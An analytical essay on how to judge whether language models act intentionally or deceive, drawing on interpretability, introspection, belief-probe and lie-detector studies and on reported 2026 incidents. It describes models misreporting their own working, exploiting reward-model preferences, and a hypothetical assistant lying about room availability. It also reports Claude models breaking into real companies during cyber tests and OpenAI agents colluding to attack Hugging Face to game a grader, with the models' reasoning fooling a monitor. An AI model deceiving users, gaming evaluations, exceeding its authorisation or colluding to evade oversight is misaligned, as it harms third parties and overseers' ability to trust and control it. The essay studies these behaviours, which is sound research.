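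The model correctly answered that 36 + 59 is 95, using two routes at once. One estimated the total at about 92. The other gave the last digit, because the model has memorised that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 ends in 5. When the researchers asked how it got the answer, it wrote that it had added 6 and 9, carried the 1 and then added the tens. Schools teach this method, but the model had not used it. Lindsey and colleagues think that it learned to explain addition by imitating the explanations in its training text, and learned to add by a separate process.

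The model was wrong about a mechanism, and people often are too. If we ask a cyclist how she stays upright, she may say that she shifts her weight, when she mostly steers into the fall. She is still riding to the station on purpose, and she knows it. Davidson made the same point about people who tie their shoelaces but can't describe the finger movements involved. So if Claude does anything on purpose, it may have been adding 36 and 59 on purpose, even though it described its method incorrectly.

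This excuse is limited, because people carry the 1 on purpose, as a step in a method. A pupil who only estimated the total but claimed to have carried the 1 would be misreporting what she did, not just how her muscles did it. In the booking example, giving the user a false belief is also a step, taken to get the booking. A model that can't report the steps by which it adds may be no better at reporting that one.

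In another case, the model's written working hid where a number came from. The model had to find the cosine of 23,423 and multiply it by 5, and the user said he had worked it out by hand and got 4. The model has no direct way to calculate this cosine. Its working gave the value as 0.8, which it had got by dividing the user's 4 by 5. When the researchers changed the user's answer, the working reached the new one. When they gave the model a problem it could do, based on the square root of 0.64, its result stayed the same whatever the user suggested. So the model can be truly described as making its working agree with the user, but not as calculating the cosine. The researchers couldn't trace why it used the hint, though, so the evidence doesn't show that it was trying to please him.

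Training can also teach a model not to mention a reason it acts on. Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a model on invented reports that reward models, the programs that score chatbots' replies, have odd preferences, such as liking poems that end with a verse about the poem. They then trained it to exploit some of these preferences and penalised it for mentioning them. The model also exploited preferences it had not been trained to exploit, including the one about poems. Lindsey and colleagues found a feature for these preferences that was active in all 100 short conversations they tried, but in only 1 of the same 100 texts without the conversation format. When they suppressed this feature and related ones, the probability of the extra verse fell from about 48% to about 12%.

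If we asked this model why it added the verse, it would probably not give the true reason. The description "wrote what the scoring program rates highly" predicts what the model does even outside its training, and the suppression experiment shows that a representation of the program's scoring tendencies helped cause the verse. On Davidson's account, that is much better evidence of the model's reason than anything it writes about itself. However, the method gave the researchers a satisfying picture for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, so finding no hidden reason is weak evidence that there is none.

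### A word the model did not choose

Some chat software lets a user write part of the model's reply, which the model then treats as text it has already produced. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, used this to test whether a model can tell what it meant to say. He gave Claude Opus 4.1 a sentence and asked for the word that came to mind. He then inserted a random word, such as "bread", as its answer and asked whether it had meant to say that. The model usually said it was an accident.

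Lindsey then repeated the test, but this time he added a pattern of activity he had recorded for the concept of bread. He added it while the model was processing the sentence, before "bread" appeared in the reply. The model was now more likely to accept the word as its own, and in some cases it made up a reason why bread had come to mind. Lindsey tried 50 pairs of sentences and words, and the effect was larger than when he added patterns for unrelated words. It did not appear when he added the right pattern too late, while the model was processing the question about its intention.

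This is close to Anscombe's contrast between the shopper, whose list guides what he buys, and the detective, who writes down what he sees. A model in the detective's position would give the same answer with and without the added pattern, because the conversation's text is the same in both cases. Claude's answers differed, so they depended partly on its state before the word appeared. When the reply didn't fit that earlier state, Claude also treated the reply as the mistake, as the shopper would treat a purchase that didn't match his list.

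But Anscombe's agent knows what it is doing while it does it, whereas Claude answered a question afterwards. Claude may also have checked only whether it was likely to produce "bread", much as someone with a jingle in her head may expect the next line to slip out without meaning to sing it. And after Lindsey's change, Claude said it had meant a word it had never chosen, so its answer wasn't knowledge of any kind.

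Lindsey stresses that these abilities are unreliable and that nothing in ordinary use resembles his changes to the network. In a related experiment, he added a concept to the model's activity and asked whether it noticed an injected thought. Claude Opus 4.1 detected the injection and correctly named the concept about 20% of the time. It never falsely reported an injected thought in 100 trials without one.

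Two later studies followed up this injected-thought experiment. In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, Lederman and Mahowald (2026) replicated it in large open-source models and found that a model can notice that something odd has happened even when it can't reliably tell which concept was injected. In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, Macar, Yang and colleagues (including Lindsey) again found no false alarms, and they traced the ability largely to the later training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. They also found that detection improved by about 50% when they removed internal activity associated with refusing requests, so a model may be able to notice more than it normally reports.

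These results don't confirm the experiment with the inserted word. Lindsey found that injected thoughts were easiest to detect when he changed activity about two-thirds of the way through the network, whereas the effect on "bread" was strongest just over halfway. This difference suggests that the two results involve different mechanisms. If Lederman and Mahowald's finding carries over, a model might recognise that "bread" wasn't its own word without knowing what it had been about to say.

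Even a reliable version of the test would answer only part of the question about the booking assistant. If the assistant disowned the word "one", that would suggest a slip. But if it accepted the word, it could have been repeating a stock phrase, reporting an outdated record or telling a deliberate falsehood, since in each case "one" is what it was going to say.

### Choosing the rhyme before the line

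A model that produces one token at a time could still be planning ahead. Lindsey and colleagues studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku completed a couplet whose first line ends in "grab it". The model wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. The researchers had expected it to look for a rhyme only when it reached the last word.

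Changing these features at the line break changed the final word, but changing them at other points had no effect. The planned ending also influenced the words before it. When the researchers suppressed "rabbit", the model replaced "like" with a transition that suited "habit". In a random sample of 25 other poems, they inserted "rabbit" or "green" as the planned word, and the model ended its line with that word in 70% of cases. For example, a line about moonlight and a peaceful night became one about moonlight on the path of a lone white rabbit.

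We need the description "wrote a line ending in 'rabbit'" to predict what happens when somebody changes the ending. Hattiangadi and Schoubye argued that if a model intends anything, it intends to predict the missing token. That description doesn't explain these results, because it leaves out that "like" was a likely next word because the line was going to end in "rabbit". The words also partly fit Anscombe's means-end order, since the model wrote "like" to get to "rabbit" and chose "rabbit" to rhyme with "grab it".

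It is harder to say whether the planned word is an intention. Philosophers usually expect an intention to settle what the agent will do, guide the steps towards it, and lead the agent to find another way if the first is blocked. The planned word guides the steps, but it is less clear that it settles what the model will do, since "rabbit" and "habit" were active together, more like a shortlist than a decision. To test whether the model finds another way, researchers could force the second line to begin with different words, such as "He ran from the", and see whether the model still steers it to "rabbit". The evidence for planning is also uneven, because the researchers found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined.

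The same model can also write a word without aiming to. In one puzzle, the first letters of four words spelled "bomb", and the prompt asked the model to put the letters together and explain how to make one. The model normally refuses such requests, but this time it wrote the word and began to comply, stopping only when it started a new sentence. The tracing showed that separate features had contributed the letters and that nothing in the network had combined them into the idea of a bomb. The model did not represent what it was writing until the word was in its output. If it acted intentionally, its output was intentional under the description "joined the initials" but not under "wrote 'bomb'", just as Oedipus intentionally struck a man but did not intentionally strike his father.

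The two cases suggest looking at what is active in the model before it writes "Only" in the booking example. If the assistant planned to hurry the user, a representation of her hurrying, or at least of the scarcity of rooms, should be active by then. Suppressing that representation at that point should change the whole sentence.

### What a model believes while it plays a part

To call the false number a lie, we also need to know what the assistant believed, which can be hard to establish when it is playing a role. Suppose the hotel tells its model to play Clara, a receptionist who is convinced that the hotel is nearly full. The model might come to believe this too, or it might write her lines without believing them.

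In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) had models play historical figures such as Darwin, who would have accepted claims we now know are false. They measured belief with a *probe*, a simple classifier that learns to separate true statements from false ones by the network's internal activity. On their scale, the average false statement scores 0 and the average true one scores 1. They also challenged the model after it had made a false claim, to see whether it would stand by the claim, and asked questions whose answers depended on it.

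With instructions alone, Llama 3.3 70B answered as the character every time it was asked who it was, but the instructions barely changed what the model represented as true. The table shows the results for the same model after further training.

| Training | Rise in probe score of the false claims | Stood by the claim | Reasoned from the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| On 300 answers written in character | 0.05 | 14.2% | 34.5% |
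| On a written account of the character's outlook, then on the character's descriptions of itself | 0.124 | 62.3% | 70.1% |
| On narrow bad examples that make a model behave badly in general (*emergent misalignment*) | 0.28 | 56% | 82% |

The last row is not directly comparable with the others, because Sturgeon and colleagues tested that model on different falsehoods, such as denials of historical atrocities. Still, the model in the middle row stood by its claims about as firmly as the misaligned one, although its probe scores had risen less than half as far, so the measures can give different results. Sturgeon and colleagues also acknowledge that the probe may respond to how coherent or likely a statement is, rather than to whether the model believes it.

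On this evidence, the hotel's instructions would make the model talk like Clara without making it believe that the hotel was nearly full. But some instructions do seem to change beliefs. In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, researchers at Google DeepMind told their company's model, Gemini, that it was Qwen, another company's model, and found it very hard to get Gemini to admit otherwise. When they told it to *pretend* to be Qwen, the effect disappeared.

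The hotel's wording could make the same difference. If the hotel states in its instructions that one room is left, the model may believe it, as it believed the record in the stale-record variant. If the hotel tells the model to pretend that one room is left, the model probably still believes there are four.

Playing a role can also mean that a model doesn't intend to deceive anyone. One test of honesty casts the model as a secret service agent who is hiding a security breach, and the President asks whether everything is safe. Gemini 2.5 Pro replied that it was, but it wrote the reply like a scene from a novel, describing the agent's posture and steady voice. When the DeepMind researchers asked Gemini to guess who would write such prompts, it often named AI safety researchers. A novelist who writes a lying character isn't lying, and a model that takes the whole exchange for fiction may not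 be either. The hotel's user is a real customer, so investigators should test the assistant with messages that look like they come from real customers.

### Lie detectors

Detecting lies directly would be simpler, and several research groups have built detectors. To test one, they need models that are known to be lying. These are hard to make, because a model that has learned to claim that the sky is green may have come to believe it, or may produce the sentence as a reflex. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) examined seven families of models that other researchers had trained to misbehave, and found limited evidence that most of them believed the opposite of what they said.

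The researchers therefore trained 13 models of their own. Some treat every user as a woman, or every user as a man, but deny knowing the user's gender. In its reasoning, a model that treats users as women writes that the user is female and that it should say it doesn't know. But the training text contained reasoning of this kind, so the model could have been reciting it. To check, the researchers set tasks where the belief mattered but nobody asked about it. For example, they asked for a French translation of "Yesterday I went to the bakery", where the French verb ending depends on the speaker's gender. Models built on Qwen 3.5 acted on the trained belief in 60% of these tasks, and models built on the newer Qwen 3.6 did so in 78%.

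Cooney and colleagues then compared three detectors on these models and on models that had only been told to lie. Each score is the average of the share of lies detected and the share of honest answers classified as honest, so guessing would score 0.5. The scores below are medians across models.

| Detector | What it uses | Instructed lies | Trained lies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo | Internal activity during the reply | 0.85 | 0.52 |
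| Did-You-Lie | Internal activity when the model answers "Did you lie?" | 0.81 | 0.65 |
| Unrelated Questions | Probabilities of "yes" and "no" in answer to 50 unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 |

Two of the detectors performed close to chance on the trained lies. A fourth method, in which another model reads the written reasoning and judges whether the first model lied, scored 0.82. But the researchers had kept only cases in which the hidden belief showed in the reasoning, which favours any method that reads it. They conclude that current detectors can't support confident claims about what a model believes, though the detectors may still help in a wider investigation.

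The trained models also illustrate a circularity in this research. To confirm that a model is lying, researchers need evidence of what it believes, so they can test detectors only on lies they can already identify some other way. If a detector goes off when the booking assistant writes "one", that is a reason to look further. But even a perfect detector would show only that the assistant didn't believe its sentence, not what the sentence was for.

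### From outputs to mechanisms

Animals raise a similar problem. A dog that wants to play in the garden may whine at the door as if it needed the toilet. It may have learned only that whining opens the door, or it may be trying to give its owner a false belief. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* recommends watching what the dog does when the owner is plainly sceptical. If it keeps whining the same way, that suggests a habit. This approach suits language models because researchers can put a model in many slightly different situations and compare the results.

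*From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, a September 2026 preprint by the independent researcher Yakov Shkolnikov, turns this into a sequence of checks. He imagines a program that tosses one coin to decide whether to trade on inside information and another to decide whether to admit it. A quarter of the time it will trade and deny it, but never because the denial would mislead somebody. He argues that we should rule out explanations like this before we say that a model deceived someone. He ran his checks on two open-weight models, Gemma 4 26B and Qwen 3.6 27B.

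We can check whether a model had already made the choice it later reports. Shkolnikov told the models to choose secretly from ten options and reply only "DONE". When he later asked which option they had chosen, the answers were spread over all ten. Every run had the same text up to "DONE", and therefore the same state, so no run could already contain a choice of its own. When the instructions named a secret option, the models gave it about 99.9% of the probability. So if we ask the booking assistant afterwards what it had been planning, it may work out an answer on the spot, even if it would have reported a real plan correctly.

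Another check is whether the model gave the false answer a higher probability than the true one, since the selection routine sometimes picks an unlikely token. Shkolnikov gave the models an equipment log and asked yes-or-no questions about it. In most cases, the routine's settings ruled out the false answer. Where they didn't, about one sampled answer in five was false, including some where the model had given the true answer the higher probability. If the booking assistant had given "four" a probability of 0.8 and "one" 0.2, and the routine picked "one", the user would have received a false number that the model had rated less likely.

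The most relevant check for deception is whether a model is less inclined to give a false answer when that answer can't mislead anyone. Shkolnikov adapted a well-known scenario in which a trading program called Alpha has used an inside tip and its manager, Amy, asks about it. Amy already knows about the tip in one version but not in the other. With nothing at stake in the answer, Gemma's preference for concealing the tip was 33 percentage points higher when Amy didn't know, and Qwen's was 13 points higher. This is evidence that the models' answers depended on what the listener already knew. But the effect varied greatly with the wording of the question. The differences were 59 points for Gemma and 25 for Qwen when "yes" meant admitting the tip, but 8 and 1 when "no" meant admitting it.

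Shkolnikov also gave Alpha the aim of maximising returns. Concealment rose when it protected the gains, as expected, but it also rose a little when it forfeited them. Perhaps the mention of profit made the models write like a shady trader, regardless of the effect on returns. The experiment can't settle this, because the models failed checks on whether they had understood what each answer would cost. It does suggest that, in the booking example, if the assistant gives the false number when we tell it to fill rooms, we should also test a case where the false number would leave rooms empty.

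In the last experiment, the models concealed the tip much more often when the instructions spelled out how to do it than when they gave only an aim and a reason to conceal. The difference was about 48 points for Gemma and 24 for Qwen. Shkolnikov concludes that none of this identifies an aim that belongs to the model itself, which he thinks genuine agency requires. But judging whether a single output was intentional doesn't depend on where the aim came from.

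### A test plan for the booking assistant

Suppose the investigators can run a copy of the assistant as often as they like. They vary the record, the person it is talking to and the goal in its instructions, one at a time, and use several wordings of each message. In each situation they note how often the assistant writes "one" and what probability it gave "one" before the selection routine picked a token.

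At least four explanations could fit the original false number. The assistant may have made a slip or repeated a stock line. It may have used the sentence because it tends to bring bookings, without considering what the user would believe, or it may have tried to make her believe the number so that she would book. The table shows what we would expect from each.

| Situation | Slip | Stock line | Aims only at the booking | Aims at her belief |
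|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undecided guest, record shows four | Usually "four" | "One" | "One" | "One" |
| Undecided guest, record shows nine | Usually "nine" | "One" | "One" | "One" |
| Guest has already booked | Usually "four" | "One" | "Four" | "Four" |
| Hotel manager asks for the number | Usually "four" | "One" | "Four" | "Four" |
| Undecided guest knows that four are left | Usually "four" | "One" | "One" | Drops the claim or explains the four away |
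| Hotel wants no more bookings | Usually "four" | "One" | "Four" or "none" | "Four" or "none" |

If the results look like a slip or a stock line, the investigators have no reason to call the output intentional under any description beyond "wrote an English sentence" or, if the assistant can make assertions, "asserted that one room was left". If the assistant gives the false number only to people who might still book, that supports "secured the booking". The main support for "gave the user the belief that one room was left" comes from the case of the guest who already knows the truth.

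That guest has to reveal her knowledge in an unusual way, because an assistant might have learned from past conversations that the line fails with people who mention the website, and drop it without considering what they believe. She could write that she is standing in the lobby and can see four keys on the rack. An assistant that adjusts to this, and to other clues it is unlikely to have seen in training, is probably keeping track of what she believes.

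Changing the record may not reveal whether the assistant knows how many rooms are left. If it writes "one" whether the record shows four or nine, it may be ignoring the record, or it may know the number and find "one" more useful. To find out, the investigators can again ask for separate rooms for three friends, a request that depends on the number without mentioning it. If the assistant offers the rooms when the record shows four but not when it shows two, it is using the record. If it also tells undecided guests that one room is left, it is saying something it acts as though it knows is false. It has then knowingly misled the user, whether or not saying something false was part of its aim.

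Investigators can also check this by changing the network's internal representations. Lindsey and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas by first representing Texas. When they replaced the features for Texas with those for California, the model answered "Sacramento" instead of "Austin". If investigators could replace the features for four rooms with those for two, and the assistant then stopped offering three rooms, they would have found the representation it uses. They could then test whether changing a representation of the guest's hesitation also changes the false number.

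Researchers can test the description "cost the user money" by telling the assistant about the cheaper hotel in some runs and telling it in others that no cheaper hotel exists. If the assistant gives the false number equally often in both cases, the extra cost is at most a foreseen side effect. If the hotel pays a bonus for every euro a guest overpays, and the assistant gives the false number more often when guests have a cheaper choice, the extra cost starts to look like part of the aim.

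The assistant might still be like Davidson's climber, repeating "Only one room is left" from its working just because the words are already there. To test for this, the investigators should put the same words into the working with no reason attached, for example as a line from an old leaflet. If the assistant then repeats them to guests just as often, the reasons in its original working probably weren't guiding it.

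Researchers can also test how far to trust the assistant's account of what it meant to say. They insert "Only one room is left" into a conversation where the assistant was about to write that four were left, then ask whether it meant to say that. They ask the same about sentences it wrote itself. Its answers deserve some weight only if it accepts its own sentences more often than the inserted ones, which would show that it has some access to what it was going to say.

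Before relying on these results, the investigators should test the plan on assistants they have built to behave in known ways. They could train one to repeat the line in every message, instruct another to use it only on undecided guests, and have a third draw its number at random. If colleagues who haven't been told which assistant is which can't work it out from the results, the plan needs more situations or more runs.

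Real results will probably be mixed. Suppose the assistant writes "one" to 60% of undecided guests and to 45% of those who have already booked. It often seems to be using a stock line, but the guest's indecision also makes a difference. Of every 100 undecided guests, 60 receive the false number, and at most 45 of those 60 would also have received it if they had already booked. So for at least 15 of the 60, or a quarter, the false number depended on their being undecided.

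We can't tell from these percentages whether the user in the booking example was one of that quarter. If the hotel has kept the full text of her conversation and the random numbers used to pick each token, the investigators can run the conversation again, changing only the fact that she hadn't booked yet. If the assistant now writes "four", her indecision made the difference to the sentence she received.

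## The 2026 test incidents: real systems taken for simulated ones

In July 2026, Anthropic announced that three of its Claude models had broken into the systems of real organisations during tests. For the most part, the models had written in their reasoning that these systems were part of the test. Anthropic later used the transcripts to judge what the models had done on purpose, much as we imagined investigators doing with the booking assistant.

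The tests were "capture-the-flag" exercises, in which a model has to break into a made-up company's computers and bring back a hidden piece of data, the flag. Anthropic had told the models they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and the firm that provided the test environment had left the machines online. The instructions set no limits on where to look for the flag. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs and found six in which a model had affected a real organisation.

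### What each model thought it was attacking

Four of the six runs involved Claude Opus 4.7 and the same real company, which had almost the same name as the fictional target. In all four, the model eventually wrote that the system was real, but it never stopped for that reason. In two, it reasoned that the real company must be part of the exercise.

In one run, Claude Mythos 5 wrote early on that if this was the real internet, its plan would be a real attack and "NOT okay". It then concluded that the internet was simulated, partly because the computers showed the year as 2026, which it took as a sign of staging. Its attack reached 15 outside systems and led it into a security company it hadn't known existed. When outside systems reacted, it took them for scripted actors.

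In the sixth run, an internal research model treated the real computers it found as exercise machines. Later it recognised the name of a real company, declared the company out of scope, and stopped.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) added a fourth incident, from January. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had accidentally made its own target unreachable. It tried to quit the task eight times, but a fault in the test software prevented this, and it went on to enter a third party's system. Its reasoning usually described the systems it was attacking as part of the exercise and never addressed whether it had permission.

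The models were trying to attack the exercise target, much as Hamlet was trying to kill the king when he killed the man behind the arras. But "attacked the exercise target" isn't a true description of any of these break-ins, because the real companies were not the target. "Broke into a real company" is true, and whether a model did that intentionally depends on what it believed at the time.

| Run | Trying to attack the exercise target? | Intentionally breaking into a real company? |
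|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7, before it recognised the company | Yes | No |
| Opus 4.7, afterwards | Yes in two runs, less clear in the other two | It knew the company was real but may have believed it had permission |
| Mythos 5 | Yes | No, if it believed what it wrote |
| Internal research model | Yes, until it stopped | No |
| Early Opus 4.6 | Yes | No, if it believed what it wrote |

Opus 4.7 is hard to judge because "break into" implies a lack of permission. A locksmith hired to test a bank's doors isn't burgling it, even though he knows the bank is real. Anthropic questioned Opus at several points in one of the four transcripts. When asked, the model said that the company was real 89% of the time and that it had authorisation 75% of the time. But when Anthropic then asked who had authorised it, the model always conceded that nobody had. That concession is weak evidence of what it believed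 during the attack, since the follow-up was a leading question and the model could have worked out the answer on the spot.

Anthropic also restarted the transcript near the attack and changed what the model saw. With no change, Opus acted against the real company in about 69% of re-runs, counting visits to its public pages. When Anthropic added a record showing that the business was years old, the rate was 67%. It fell to 23% when a notice on the company's system forbade access, and to zero when a message from the operator did.

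The fact that the company was real therefore seems to have neither attracted nor deterred Opus. Permission made a difference, although Opus may have obeyed the notice without holding any belief about permission. Opus raised the question of ownership or authorisation in only 1.5% of re-runs. I think Opus intentionally entered a system it knew to be a real company's, but the evidence doesn't show that it intentionally did so without permission.

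The internal research model did stop when it recognised a real company, but when Anthropic re-ran the transcript from that point, the model backed off within ten actions only 5.5% of the time. It never backed off when Anthropic replaced the company's name with an invented one, and it always did when Anthropic wrote into its reasoning that the company was real. So the model would stop once it had concluded that its target was real, but it rarely drew that conclusion from the available evidence.

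### When a convenient belief stops excusing

Suppose the booking assistant reads "4 rooms left", writes in its reasoning that the user is probably a tester, so a false number can't hurt anyone, and then gives a false number. If it believes this, it has not intentionally misled a real guest. But if it reaches this conclusion only when a false number would win a booking, we would suspect that it believes the user is a tester because the belief lets it give the false number, or that it doesn't believe it at all.

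A belief can be convenient and still sincere. A demolition worker who hears a voice inside a building might decide that it is a radio because he wants to finish by five. If he really believes this, he doesn't intentionally kill the person inside. But he does intentionally knock down the building without checking, and he may deserve a great deal of blame for that.

Mythos 5 had good reason to believe at first that it was in a simulation, because Anthropic had told it so. The model then kept this belief as contrary evidence accumulated. Anthropic showed each piece of what the model had seen, without the surrounding context, to other copies of Mythos 5, and they judged 79% of the pieces to be evidence of a real system. During the run, the model had clearly labelled only 1% that way. This comparison probably exaggerates the bias, because the copies had not read the instruction that there was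 no internet, and because the 1% counts only what the model wrote down.

The way Mythos 5's answers changed over time is harder to explain innocently. Anthropic paused the transcript at many points and asked the model whether its actions might affect real systems. Shortly after the model committed to the attack, it acknowledged that they might in about 88% of its answers. That figure then fell to about 15%, and it was near zero when the attack went live. If the model had been following the evidence, the figure should have risen. The model also admitted possible harm more often when Anthropic described the question as private (27% compared with 13%), though Anthropic calls this effect small.

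Habit may explain part of this. Anthropic trains its models largely in simulated settings, where "this is simulated" is usually the right conclusion, and suspects this makes them too ready to conclude the same elsewhere. But that habit doesn't easily explain why the model first acknowledged the risk and later denied it.

Anthropic re-ran the Mythos 5 transcript from the point where the model was about to commit itself, adding signs that the internet was real. With these signs, the share of re-runs in which the model wrote that its target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but it went ahead about 45% of the time with or without them. It abandoned that line of attack completely only when Anthropic added a statement that the system was live and not a replica. Even then, in 22% of re-runs it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing.

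So Mythos 5 cared to some extent whether its target was real. But it can't have relied on a firm belief that the target was simulated, because it went ahead just as often after writing that the target might be real. It seems to have acted on something closer to "nobody has proved that this is real". An agent that proceeds on that basis intentionally risks breaking into a real company, even if it doesn't intentionally break into one, and Anthropic calls this fault recklessness.

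On this view, a convenient belief no longer excuses an agent that notices the belief may be false and carries on without checking. The belief can still count against the more serious charge, that the agent broke into a real company on purpose, provided the agent would have stopped on learning the truth.

A later case casts doubt on whether Mythos 5 always meets this condition. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) covers a test in which the UK's AI Security Institute deliberately gave the model internet access. In 9 of 43 runs, the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations. TecnoAndroid's *Claude Mythos 5 attacca GitHub durante un test di sicurezza*, an Italian press report on the findings of the institute's further investigation, states that telling the model a real person was on the other side did not reduce the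 rate of attacks. The model reportedly acknowledged more than once that an action would be harmful and took it anyway. If it believed what the institute told it, its earlier mistake no longer excuses it. But the same report says it often wrongly concluded that its targets were simulated, so it may not have believed the statement.

Tools for reading the network's internal activity don't settle what Mythos 5 believed in the original incident. In 44 of the 234 actions where Mythos 5 described the environment as simulated in its reasoning, its internal activity included a signal that the environment was real. Anthropic treats this as weak evidence because the tool that translates the activity into words can produce descriptions that the activity doesn't support.

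A convenient belief can also mislead whoever is judging the model. An AI monitor that Anthropic tested on the Mythos 5 transcript flagged only about 1% of the model's actions. When Anthropic removed the model's stated reasoning and left only its actions and their results, the monitor flagged about half. The stated reasoning had made a real attack look like a permitted exercise, which is another reason not to rely on it.

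### No goal of its own

In July, Anthropic reported no evidence that any of the models had pursued a goal of its own. It judged the incidents to be closer to an operational failure than to an alignment failure, meaning a fault in the models' dispositions. Anthropic has an interest in this reading, because a badly configured test is easier to fix and less embarrassing for a company that sells models than a model willing to attack strangers. Anthropic also claimed that whenever a model recognised a real system and continued, it did so because it assumed the system was part of the challenge, but Anthropic had described such reasoning in only two of the four Opus runs.

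In September, Anthropic withdrew part of this account. It admitted that it should not have made such strong claims about the models' beliefs based only on what the models said. It now attributes their behaviour to biased reasoning and recklessness. The admission is more credible because it goes against the company's interest. Anthropic still maintains that none of the models had a goal beyond its assigned task.

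In one experiment, Anthropic gave the internal research model a way to end the task without penalty if a fault had made the task impossible. The model always took this option within four turns of discovering that its original target was gone. This is some evidence that it did not want to break into companies for its own reasons, since it would then have had little reason to quit.

But as with the booking assistant, an action can be intentional no matter where its aim came from. Anthropic's exercise gave the models the aim of finding the flag, and the models chose which systems to attack. The companies that left the machines online are also partly responsible, but that doesn't determine what the models intended.

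METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, has agreed to investigate the four incidents, with access to transcripts and to Anthropic's staff. METR's 5 November report on Anthropic is separate from its investigation of the hacking incidents, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* Until METR publishes its findings, the evidence about what these models believed comes mainly from Anthropic, which designed the experiments and relied heavily on language models to grade the results.

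### The Hugging Face intrusion

Also in July 2026, AI agents run by OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents were taking a hacking test called ExploitGym, and many of them had accidentally received impossible tasks. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that about 1,200 agents had communicated on a shared message board, although OpenAI had meant to keep them apart. Around 700 of them took part in the attack.

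These agents had not mistaken Hugging Face for part of their test. Wijk, who works at METR, and his colleagues say the agents realised that the attack was out of scope and unethical, and joined in because they thought it would help the group cheat. Their actions were therefore intentional under the description "broke into a real company". Accounts of their motive differ. The news site The Decoder reported OpenAI's account that the agents broke in to steal solutions to the test. Wijk and his colleagues concluded that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the program that would grade them worked.

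The means-end test favours Wijk and colleagues. Within hours of setting up the message board, the agents had found a way to produce the correct flag for any of their tasks. They attacked Hugging Face anyway, so getting the answers can't have been the point. Many agents were also already confident that their tasks had no legitimate solutions, which counts against reading "solutions" as legitimate ways of completing the tasks. They lacked a way to make it look as though they had obtained the flag honestly. They believed that the scorer would read the record of each run to check this, and they hoped that Hugging Face held clues about how it did so.

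As far as Wijk and colleagues could tell, OpenAI had not implemented any such check. The agents' false belief therefore gave them a reason to break in, unlike Mythos 5's belief that it was in a simulation, which removed a reason to stop.

The investigators spent six days at OpenAI and had to delegate much of the reading to AI agents that they describe as often unreliable. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from their report, though they say they disclosed every redaction that was important to their conclusions. Their conclusion about motive also generalises about some 700 agents. Some may have joined mainly to help the others, and for those agents "trying to learn how the scorer worked" describes the group's project better than their own reason for acting.

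What OpenAI should change also depends on which of the two purposes the agents had. If they wanted answers, making the answers inaccessible would remove their reason to attack. But it would do little to stop agents that already have the answers and want to know how to use them without being caught.
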